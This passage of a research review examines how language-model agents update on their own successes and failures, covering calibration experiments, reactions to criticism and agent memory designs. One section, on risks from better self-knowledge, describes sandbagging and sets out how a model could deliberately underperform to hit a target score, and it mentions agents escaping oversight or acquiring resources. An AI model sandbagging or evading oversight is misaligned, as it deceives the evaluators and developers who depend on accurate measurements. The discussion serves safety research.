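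|---|---|---|---|
| 8 machines, −1 to 1 euro | 63% | 64% | 78% |
| 4 machines, 0 to 1 point | 75% | 74% | 79% |
| 8 machines, about $12 to $39 | 63% | 72% | 93% |
| 10 machines, about $8 to $92 | 97% | 81% | 94% |
| 8 machines, $10 to $44 | 50% | 58% | 72% |

When the prompt only listed the payoffs, the models showed a significant bias in two of the five tasks. When it also included comparisons, they showed a significant bias in four. The comparisons added no new information, because the payoffs were already in the prompt. They raised accuracy on the familiar groups from 75% to 82% but lowered it on new pairings from 77% to 73%. Wording alone can therefore change what a model learns from its results, though the comparisons emphasised which machine had won and did not make any outcome sound more dramatic.

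Relative valuation can make a large payoff count for too little. When a round has only two payoffs, the higher one has the same relative value whether it is higher by $1 or by $20. In one task, the models also tended to prefer machines that paid more most of the time, even when their average payoff was lower.

These four models are old, and it is unclear how strongly current ones value payoffs this way.

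### Tests of loss aversion

People often dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, a bias called *loss aversion*. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including this one. Each model chose between a certain gain and a gamble with an even chance of winning a multiple of that gain or losing the same amount. The models' average score was 0.33, where 0 means no bias and 1 means the strongest bias. GPT-4o scored 0.62 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.01.

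Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as the better bet on average, but that is true only if the multiple is above 3, and their design requires only that it be above 2. If the multiple is 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.75 times the certain gain on average, so a model is right to turn it down. Even if the multiple is above 3, a model might choose the certain gain because it prefers certainty, whether or not the gamble involves a loss.

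A separate test compared the weight given to three good and three bad features of something, then repeated the comparison with every feature reversed. GPT-4o scored 0.04, so it showed little sign of weighting bad features more heavily. Neither test involved learning from repeated results.

### What the availability tests measure

The availability heuristic seems directly relevant to dramatic outcomes because they come to mind easily. Malberg and colleagues tested it by asking a model how likely an outcome was, with and without a recent example of that outcome in the prompt. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these questions. In it, one company plans to release new diagnostic equipment, and another "recently" suffered "a major setback" when its tool failed. The model estimates the chance that the new project will fail.

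This example is both recent and dramatic, so a higher estimate could come from either feature. Malberg and colleagues describe the effect as "induced recency". The example is also evidence, so a sensible forecaster might raise the estimate somewhat after learning that a similar product has just failed. The test has no benchmark for how large that increase should be. A better version would give every model the same example and separately vary its date and how dramatic it is.

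GPT-4o scored 0.13 on this test. The score is the change between two answers divided by the larger one, so 0.13 does not mean that its estimates rose by 13 percentage points. A rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.50, while a rise from 80% to 90% scores 0.11.

Huang and colleagues define a category of bias in which dramatic, recent or emotionally vivid events count for too much. But they test the family of biases that includes it by showing a model two chatbot responses in both orders and checking whether it picks the same position each time. This measures sensitivity to order and involves no dramatic events. GPT-4o mini picked the same position in 30% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 56% and Qwen2.5 72B in 66%.

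Huang and colleagues also looked for this family of biases inside the models by comparing two prompts. Both told the model that vivid, recent or emotionally striking events are easier to recall. The first added that such events often feel more likely than they are, and the second added that ease of recall is not a reliable guide. Any difference this comparison finds inside a model reflects how the model processes advice about vividness, which may differ from how it processes a vivid event. The researchers meant the first prompt to encourage the bias, but it also reads much like a warning against it.

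### Changing the words and keeping the evidence

*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of wording. It measured how much models use information about past reliability. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, swapping the reliability histories changed judgments by only 1.0 and 4.6 percentage points, while changing the order of the text changed them by 41.8 and 26.7 points. When the researchers restated the relevant facts plainly, the effect of swapping the histories rose to 25.6 and 13.6 points, so the models had given this evidence too little weight when it did not stand out.

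*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measures how much one added sentence changes a model's stated probability, varying both how the information is presented and how the answer is requested. That design could be adapted to error messages, but it concerns single pieces of news rather than a record of results.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario, for example that a company's founder had ten years of industry experience or had never run a start-up. Estimates differed between the favourable and unfavourable versions by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet. But a founder's experience is relevant to success, so the models had good reason to change their estimates.

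The main result of that study is an effect of how the question is worded. The researchers asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 scenarios. They describe 14 of the models as optimistic, but their score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so swapping the answers would not change it. A model that gives success 80% and failure 20% scores zero, no matter how unjustified its optimism is, while one that gives both 60% scores +20. A positive score therefore means that a model tends to overrate whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4's two answers added up to about 110%. The effect disappeared when the scenario stated the true rate.

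The wording of a question may affect measurements of how an agent reacts to failure. The agent may give a more pessimistic answer to "How likely is the next call to fail?" than to "How likely is it to succeed?", even if the log is the same.

### A direct test of dramatic wording

None of these studies keeps an agent's results fixed and changes only how alarming the feedback sounds. The currency converter's log could provide such a test.

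| Part of the prompt | Plain version | Dramatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Calls 1 to 10 | Ten successes | Ten successes |
| Call 11 | "Error: conversion failed. No amount returned." | "DISASTER!!! Conversion failed horribly. No amount returned." |
| Calls 12 to 21 | Ten successes | Ten successes |
| Note | "Failures are independent and cost 1 point each. Error messages are worded at random." | The same note |
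| Questions | "How likely is call 22 to succeed? Would you use this converter or one that works 90% of the time?" | The same questions |

With the starting counts used earlier, the right estimate is 0.913 in both versions. A model with different starting beliefs could reasonably give another number, but it should give the same one for both versions. The experimenter would need many pairs of messages, since a single word such as "disaster" might have an effect of its own. Some plain messages should also be as long as the dramatic ones, because a longer message takes up more of the prompt.

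Small changes to the log would test the other features. Raising the penalty for each converter failure to 50 points, while keeping the rival's at 1, should make the model choose the rival without lowering its estimate of the converter's success rate. Rewording one success as a triumph would show whether dramatic good news has a similar effect to dramatic bad news. To test rarity, the experimenter could use logs with more failures and check whether the learning rate for each failure falls more than the evidence justifies. Moving the failure to call 21 would show whether drama and recency reinforce each other.

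The experimenter should also run both versions without the note. If the dramatic message lowers the estimate only when the note is absent, the model may be treating alarming words as a sign of a serious fault, which can be reasonable when nothing in the prompt rules out such a fault.

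## What agents learn from their own successes and failures

An agent's track record is evidence about the agent as well as its tools. If a currency conversion fails because the agent wrote the call badly, the agent has learned about its own ability but not about the converter. Agents need estimates of their ability to decide whether to attempt a task, ask for help or give up.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether experience improves models' estimates of their own chances of success. In one experiment, models accepted or declined a series of paid coding jobs. In another, agents judged their chances while working through long software tasks.

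### Nine contracts in a row

In the first experiment, the model played a software contractor and received nine offers, one after another, each to write a Python function. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct function earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Declining earned nothing, and the model did not find out whether it would have succeeded. All earlier offers, decisions, submissions and results stayed in the prompt.

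Barkan and colleagues drew the jobs from 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each of the 512 possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a row of nine appeared once, so the model could do exactly half of the jobs. If it predicted its own success perfectly, it would accept half of the offers and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

After eight contracts, every model still predicted an average success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1's predictions barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions somewhat but accepted far fewer contracts. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than any Sonnet model.

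Over the nine contracts, Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at telling tasks it could do from tasks it could not. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher estimate of success to a random task it can do than to a random task it cannot. Random guessing would score 0.5.

A model's profit could rise even if it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, because it could make better use of the skill it had. The average profit per offer is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks a model accepts and the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts, so a model that declined offers at random would gain nothing. For example, a model that accepts 98% of solvable tasks and 85% of unsolvable ones earns 6.5 cents per offer. If it becomes more selective with the same skill, it might accept 70% and 30%, which earns 20 cents.

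A model can learn correctly and still predict more than a 50% chance of success after eight contracts, half of them successful. For example, a learner that starts with counts of four successes and one failure expects to succeed 80% of the time, and after four more of each it correctly expects 8/13, or 62%. GPT-4.1's estimate moved by only 2 points, which is harder to defend, because a starting belief of 80% would have to carry as much weight as about 100 earlier results for eight mixed results to move it so little.

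The lessons people learn from failure do not always last either. In an experiment in *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), participants lowered their estimates as their performance declined, but later became as confident of reaching the higher levels as they had been before the task. Other evidence suggests people adjust more than models do. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* reports a study using trivia, predictions and a drawing game, in which people adjusted their confidence after doing badly but four language models did not.

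### Why acceptance fell more than confidence

Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated chance of success. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to *risk aversion*, a preference for avoiding even fair gambles. With equal gains and losses, a model maximizing average profit would accept any contract it estimated it had more than a 50% chance of completing. The tested models required a higher chance than that, so a small drop in confidence could lead them to decline many contracts.

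The instructions may account for some of this caution. They told the model to decline any contract on which it was "not confident", a stricter standard than a 50% chance. They also told it to take particular note of contracts it had accepted and failed, as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly reacted to these failures even though its instructions singled them out, and Sonnet might have reacted less without those instructions.

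Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions closely matched their own estimates of their chances of success, and called the models approximately rational. But each model had to write its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, which would make the two more likely to match.

### The effect of the latest contract

The contract experiment is a good test for a recency effect. Because every arrangement of solvable and unsolvable tasks appeared once, the result of one contract did not help predict whether the next was solvable. A model could learn its overall success rate from past results, but their order should not have mattered.

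The published averages show that the models responded too little to a mixed record, but not whether they reacted strongly to the latest result. The averages cover histories in which half of the tasks were solvable on average, so strong reactions to successes and failures could cancel out. Suppose a model accepts every contract and predicts 90% after a success and 70% after a failure. From the second contract on, its average prediction is 80%, the same as that of a model that predicts 80% regardless of its results. GPT-4.1's nearly flat line is consistent with either pattern.

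The appendices give averages for each of the nine contracts but do not split them by whether the previous contract succeeded. This split would be simple for a model that accepted every contract. In 140 of the 512 sequences, the first eight contracts include four successes and four failures, and the eighth is a failure in half of these and a success in the other half. If the model were less confident about the ninth contract when the eighth had failed, the order of results would be affecting its estimate. For a model that declined some contracts, the comparison would have to use only the results it saw and also match the number of declined offers.

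*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) includes a similar test, but about a partner's reliability. A model reads one of two histories, then decides whether to give its partner a job. The histories differ only in whether the partner succeeded or failed at an unrelated job in the latest round. The partner has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the new job either way, so the model should delegate in both cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 962 of the main test's 972 decisions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 787. These totals cover 23 kinds of situation, so they do not show how often an irrelevant last failure misled a model.

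### Confidence during long software tasks

In Barkan and colleagues' other experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks that involved fixing problems in existing software. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

All the models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their ability to tell the two apart first improved and then fell below its starting level. Models that could reason at length before each step did no better than the others.

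Later tool results in a software task often deserve more weight, because a test of the finished repair is more informative than a first look at the code. The agents erred by growing more confident of success even in attempts that were going to fail. It is again unclear whether they overreacted to the latest result, because the averages do not separate estimates made just after an error from the rest.

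Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite trend during the work. They had a second copy of each model judge the first copy's attempts at 100 software tasks. The judge read either the record of the work so far, at three points, or only the finished code change.

| Model | True success rate | Predicted at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | From the finished change |
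|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The growing doubt brought GPT's and Gemini's confidence closer to their true success rates but was a poor guide to which attempts would fail. Confidence fell about as much for successful attempts as for failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more for the successful ones. The judges were then much more optimistic about the finished changes, which often looked plausible even when they did not work.

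When Kaddour and colleagues told the judge to look for bugs, its predictions became more pessimistic. GPT's predictions fell by about 11 points for changes that worked and 12 for those that did not, so the instruction did not help it recognise bad work.

### Criticism of an agent's own answer

Agents also get feedback when someone, such as a user or another agent, disagrees with them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two figures was a city's latitude. The model then received advice from an imaginary second model with a stated accuracy, and could change its answer. The prompt either showed or hid the model's first answer.

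Most of the detailed results come from Google's Gemma 3 12B. When advice contradicted its first answer, the model changed its answer 39% of the time if the first answer was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden. Without advice, showing the model its first answer made it about 21 percentage points too confident, although the answer added no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*.

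The bias disappeared when the prompt said that the visible answer came from another model. Copying does not seem to explain the bias. When researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, the model corrected it about 75% of the time. In Gumaan's much smaller models, by contrast, copying was the main cause of repeated tool calls.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a fall 2.58 times as large would leave the model at 37%, so it would switch.

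An ideal model would switch only when the adviser is more likely to be right than the model's first answer. The table compares that rule with the confidence level below which Gemma switched more than half the time. Gemma's first answer was again hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal model switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

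The first row is the most telling, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information.

A recency effect alone cannot explain this overreaction, because supporting advice came at the same late point in the prompt and Gemma's response to it was only about 1.1 times the correct size. The model seems to react to contradiction in particular. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, though deference alone would not explain why they keep answers they can see.

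The same model can thus look stubborn or easily swayed depending on whether it can see its earlier answer. An agent can normally see its own actions in its log, which should make it more stubborn. This might help explain why Barkan and colleagues' agents gained confidence in their own work while Kaddour and colleagues' judges lost confidence. But the models, tasks and prompts also differed, and when Kaddour and colleagues had models judge both their own finished work and another model's, GPT favoured its own while Gemini favoured GPT's.

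A model that gives in to criticism can also become too sure of its new answer. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B was more overconfident in its second reply, after a critical or persuasive message, than in its first. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models remember where earlier material came from, corrective feedback instead lowered the models' stated confidence, but that confidence did not track which answers were right.

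### Giving a model its own record

A language model has no built-in memory of how often it has been right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that training on past results improved predictions of whether an answer was correct, and that models were little or no better at judging their own answers than at judging another model's. A written record might therefore help a model judge itself much as it would help an outsider.

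In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), four models each played 50 rounds of a game in which they answered a question about a common misconception and stated their confidence. They gained points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones, with large penalties for confident mistakes (87 points at 90% confidence and 187 at 99%). The researchers then gave the models the round-by-round record at the start of prompts containing other questions, on academic subjects, trivia and mathematics.

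They tested the record with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

| Prompt | Calibration error | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.311 | 63.5% | 0.641 |
| With the record | 0.279 | 62.6% | 0.658 |
| With reasoning | 0.166 | 77.8% | 0.692 |
| With both | 0.130 | 77.4% | 0.677 |

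Reasoning accounted for most of the improvement, partly because it raised accuracy towards the confidence the models already reported. Adding the record to reasoning reduced the calibration error further but slightly worsened the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. As with Sonnet 3.5's contracts, experience mainly changed how cautious the models were overall.

Fang and colleagues suggest that large losses act as "salient anchors", because the model with the biggest losses, Llama 3.1 8B, improved most. But that model also had the most room to improve. A second scoring system with milder penalties is a better test, and it produced nearly the same calibration (an average difference of 0.011), which is evidence against a strong salience effect.

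The scores may have mattered little. The milder scoring system does not reward honest confidence, although Fang and colleagues say that both systems do. Under the milder system, a model that is right 60% of the time scores highest by always claiming the highest confidence allowed. Calibration still improved, perhaps because each line of the record also gave the model's accuracy so far and labelled the model overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

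Those running figures also protect against a recency effect. The last line gives the model's accuracy over the whole game, so even a model that relied on that line alone would be using a summary of every round. This could be why ten rounds worked about as well as fifty. With 100 rounds, Llama's calibration on the academic questions got worse. When agents write their own lessons from past tasks, the latest entry may not represent the whole record.

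### Training agents to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, changed the model's weights instead of its prompt. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated c, its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Training rewarded the agent for succeeding, and also gave each step a calibration reward, in its basic form

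1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that expects to succeed 20% of the time earns the highest average reward by saying 20%.

Four versions of this training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without making the agent worse at the game. Much of the gain came from learning how rarely it succeeded. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that ignored the game and always reported 6% confidence would have a calibration error near zero.

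After training, the agent's first estimates also gave some indication of which tasks it would solve. Before training, in one check of 64 tasks where it always gave its most probable reply, it put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step of every task. Across the first three steps of all attempts, the 10% where it was most confident led to success 56 to 66% of the time, up from 49%.

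Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. The agent showed no clear improvement on this measure in ALFWorld. It had learned to recognise hard tasks, but not to tell from the results so far whether the current attempt was going well. In a second game, TextWorld, the agent got better at judging early in an attempt whether it was going well, though the gain disappeared when Hathidara counted all steps.

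### Risks from better self-knowledge

Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence currently limits some dangerous uses of AI. An agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection whenever an action fails, so it would be more dangerous if it could predict which actions would fail. The same applies to an AI system that tries to escape oversight or acquire resources against its developers' wishes. Some of the tested models already used past results to make more profitable decisions, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly.

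Barkan and colleagues also discuss *sandbagging*, in which an AI deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model aims to score 45%. It can answer 60% of the questions but estimates that it can answer 90%, so it tries on half of them and deliberately fails the rest. It scores only 30%. They think current models would undershoot their targets by enough for evaluators to detect.

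This protection may be easier to lose than the others. To hit a target score on average, a model only needs to know how often it succeeds overall. The model in the example could pick three quarters of the questions at random, try only on those, and score about 45%. Fang and colleagues' game records and Hathidara's training both improved models' knowledge of their overall success rate. To choose profitable contracts or safe moments to act, a model needs to know which tasks it will fail, and experience has improved that knowledge much less.

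## Lessons written to memory after a single outcome

An agent's log normally disappears from its prompt when a session ends. To carry experience into later sessions, the agent needs a memory outside the prompt, usually a store of short texts that the harness can add to later prompts. The agent often stores a lesson drawn from an outcome, not the outcome itself. If the currency converter works twenty times and then fails, the lesson might be "use the other converter", and later sessions could read it without seeing the twenty successes.

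### How agents keep experience between sessions

Reflexion, a memory design from 2023, has an agent write notes about its own failures. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) describes a system in which one part attempts a task, another scores the attempt, and a third writes a short post-mortem that goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The system keeps only one to three of these notes because longer lists contained contradictory advice. According to Nakayashiki, it writes them after failed attempts, so an agent that succeeded twenty times and failed once would have a single note, about the failure.

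ReasoningBank, from 2025, also learns from successes. After each task, a model reads the record and writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a description and a few sentences of advice. The model follows different instructions for successful and failed tasks. Before a new task, the system retrieves the most relevant items.

In other systems, a model keeps revising its notes. When A-MEM stores a new note, for example, it rewrites the descriptions of the older notes linked to it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a simpler arrangement in which Claude creates, edits and deletes its own text files and checks them before starting a task.

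### Memory that favours recent and important events

Some designs give recent and dramatic events extra weight on purpose. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village whose characters are run by a language model. To decide which memories a character should read before acting, the program gives each one a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six game days. Importance is the model's rating of the event, from 1 (mundane) to 10 (extremely poignant, such as a break-up). Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three together, and puts the memories with the highest totals into the prompt.

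Suppose an agent with this kind of memory calls the converter once a day for 21 days, and call 11 fails. The model rates the failure 8 and each success 2. If these are the agent's only memories, all equally relevant and not yet retrieved, the failure scores 1 for importance and 0.23 for recency, while the latest success scores 0 and 1. The failure therefore ranks first, at 1.23 against 1, despite being ten days old. If five memories fit in the prompt, the agent reads the failure and four successes. With the starting counts used earlier, it would estimate a success rate of 0.714, instead of the 0.913 it would estimate from all 21 calls, even if it correctly weighed everything it read.

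Retrieving the failure also resets its recency score to 1, which makes the agent likely to retrieve it again next time. In a larger memory with a wider range of events, the failure's advantage would be smaller.

The characters also write *reflections*, general conclusions that they store as memories. The program starts a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which takes 16 events rated 10 or 76 events rated 2. The characters therefore draw more conclusions per event from dramatic periods than from quiet ones.

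This is acceptable in a simulation of human behaviour, but it becomes an error when an agent treats the retrieved memories as a fair sample of how often a tool works.

### What current systems do

Sheverev and colleagues report that most retrieval-based memories still use the *Generative Agents* scheme. *Memory*, a page in the documentation for the agent framework CrewAI, gives a similar formula with adjustable weights. For a fast-moving project, it suggests a recency weight of 0.5 with a half-life of seven days, and an importance weight of 0.2. A week of ageing then lowers a new memory's score by 0.25 points, more than the 0.2 points separating the least and most important events. For long-lasting technical knowledge, it suggests a recency weight of 0.1 with a half-life of 180 days, so the drop after a week is less than 0.003 points. The developer therefore controls the strength of this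 part of the recency effect.

Removing repetition from a memory can also distort it. When a new CrewAI record closely resembles an old one, a model decides whether to merge or delete them. In the documentation's example, a sentence saved three times ends up as one record. This is sensible for facts, but twenty notes that the converter worked could also be merged into one, leaving one success beside one failure. Nemori, another system that Sheverev and colleagues describe, stores an episode only if it is surprising given what the memory already contains, so it would tend to keep the failure and skip most of the successes.

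*RoutePrism* (2026) tests whether the order in which records arrive changes the resulting memory by building it twice from the same records, once in their original order and once in reverse. In one example, the memory program groups four records and keeps only the last to arrive, so reversing them replaces the only record that could answer the user's question. This is an extreme recency effect, and it happens before the answering model receives any input.

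Anthropic's memory files have no retrieval score, so what gets attention depends on what Claude chooses to write and read, but Anthropic advises developers to delete files that have not been accessed for a long time.

### An experiment with chance outcomes

Nakayashiki tested whether a lesson from a chance outcome changes an agent's next decision. The experiment used 256 invented situations, each with a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. The gap was always large enough that one more result could not change which tool had the higher success rate.

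For each situation, Nakayashiki wrote a previous run in which an agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and assigned the run a success or a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson about that run, using a slightly modified version of ReasoningBank's published instructions. In a fresh session, the same model read the full totals for both tools, the result of the previous run and one memory item, then named the tool it would use first. The memory item was the model's own lesson, an irrelevant fact or one of several comparisons. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers, and Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting them.

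After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they read their own lesson from the failure, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant fact instead. The lesson added no new information, because the totals and the failure were already in the prompt.

When they had only an irrelevant note, ten of the eleven models never abandoned the better tool after one late failure, and Qwen 3.8 Max abandoned it in 4.3% of cases. Current models therefore seem able to avoid overreacting to a single recent failure. But the prompt gave them totals and described the log as stable for months, so the result does not show how they would weigh a long list of separate outcomes.

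The main measure is an interaction, which separates the effect of the lesson from that of the failure itself. With matching lessons, agents chose the worse tool 0.1% of the time after a success and 11.6% after a failure. With the irrelevant fact, the rates were 0.1% and 0.4%. The interaction is the difference between these two increases, 11.2 percentage points.

The interaction was 0.042 in the half of the situations where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 0.181 in the other half. Switching is easier to defend without that statement, but the models hardly ever switched because of the failure alone. Even if every switch with the irrelevant fact had come from the other half, the rate there would have been only 0.8%.

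### What the lessons advised

The example lessons suggest how the error arose. In one, Qwen wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the alternative in the same run. That is reasonable advice for rescuing a failed run, but in the next session Qwen applied it to a new run. It started with the alternative, which had succeeded 196 times in 365, instead of the original tool, which had succeeded 309 times. When given the irrelevant fact instead, Qwen chose the original tool and explained that the earlier failure did not affect the new run.

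In one lesson, Grok 4.7 called a tool's historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check". But in one case Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance" and advised staying with the better tool.

Merely mentioning the worse tool does not seem to have caused the switches. Opus named it in 67% of its lessons from these failures and never switched, while Grok never named it and switched in 10.5% of cases. The lesson also had little effect without a fresh failure. When models read the same lesson after the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse one in only 0.2% of cases.

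The experiment cannot establish that the advice caused the models to switch. A lesson about a failure also mentions that failure a second time, and no version of the prompt did this without giving advice. If repetition alone caused some of the switches, those switches would be closer to a salience effect than to a result of bad reasoning in the lesson.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it in 0.4% of cases with their lesson and in 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. One possible reason for the contrast with failures is that ReasoningBank's instruction for failures tells the model to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent it next time, which builds in outcome bias by assuming that the agent did something wrong. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing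 the worse one.

### Two remedies and large differences between models

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added a note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

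| Model | Original lesson | With the note | Neutral instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
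| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The neutral instruction worked better on average, but it changed two things, so the experiment does not show which change helped. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Each model read only its own lessons, so a high rate could come from bad lessons or from careless reading.

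An agent that resists bad instructions can still follow a bad lesson. Kimi K3 never followed a planted memory item that told it, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool on every run, but it switched to the worse tool in 12.5% of cases after reading a lesson it had written itself.

Both remedies could also do harm. No tool in the experiment had really broken, so a model that learned nothing from failures would have scored perfectly. If the converter had been withdrawn, an instruction that makes it easy to change nothing might have delayed a necessary switch.

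The experiment covers only one part of how agent memory works. Each model read one lesson, once, and could only name one of two tools. Real agents retrieve several lessons, can test a tool before relying on it, and often lack an accurate log. A lesson could have more influence on an agent that lacks an accurate log, and less on one that can test the tool first.

### Why a lesson outlasts its outcome

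As a log of results grows, a single failure becomes a smaller share of it, even if the agent does not discount old results. A written lesson such as "switch tools after an error" does not record how many results support it, so later successes do not weaken it unless the agent or its harness revises the text.

An agent that follows the lesson stops calling the converter, so it never sees the successes that would correct the lesson. If the memory ranks items by how recently the agent used them, each retrieval can also raise the lesson's rank.

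*Experience Rot* (2026) shows that experience can keep influencing agents after it is out of date. Agents worked on tasks that depended on something learned in earlier ones. When that experience was still valid, they succeeded in 97 to 100% of cases. When it was out of date, success fell from 46% after one earlier task of the same kind to 33% after three and 26% after ten. These figures are for agents that had the earlier tasks in their conversation, but out-of-date experience also did harm when it came from memory files, retrieved notes or reusable scripts. More practice made the agents rely more on what they had learned, the opposite of overreacting to the latest outcome.

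### How closely agents follow stored experience

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, agents tend to produce very similar output, which the paper calls *experience following*. This helps when the stored attempt was right, but if the attempt was wrong, the agent can repeat the mistake. If it then stores the new attempt, it can carry the mistake into later tasks.

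They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini, that answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. The table shows success rates under different rules for what to store.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
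| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything never worked better than storing nothing new. The strictest storage rule worked best, but it requires checking against correct answers, which deployed agents rarely have.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting a memory record once the agent had used it several times with poor average results. With accurate checks, this raised the success rate from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. With a language model as the judge, the same rule lowered the success rate on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. Waiting for several uses keeps one unlucky result from deleting a record, but good records can still be deleted if the judge keeps making the same mistake.

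### When agents grade their own attempts

An agent that receives no reliable feedback may have to decide for itself whether it succeeded. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and had them grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. A memory that relies on such grades records some failures as successes.

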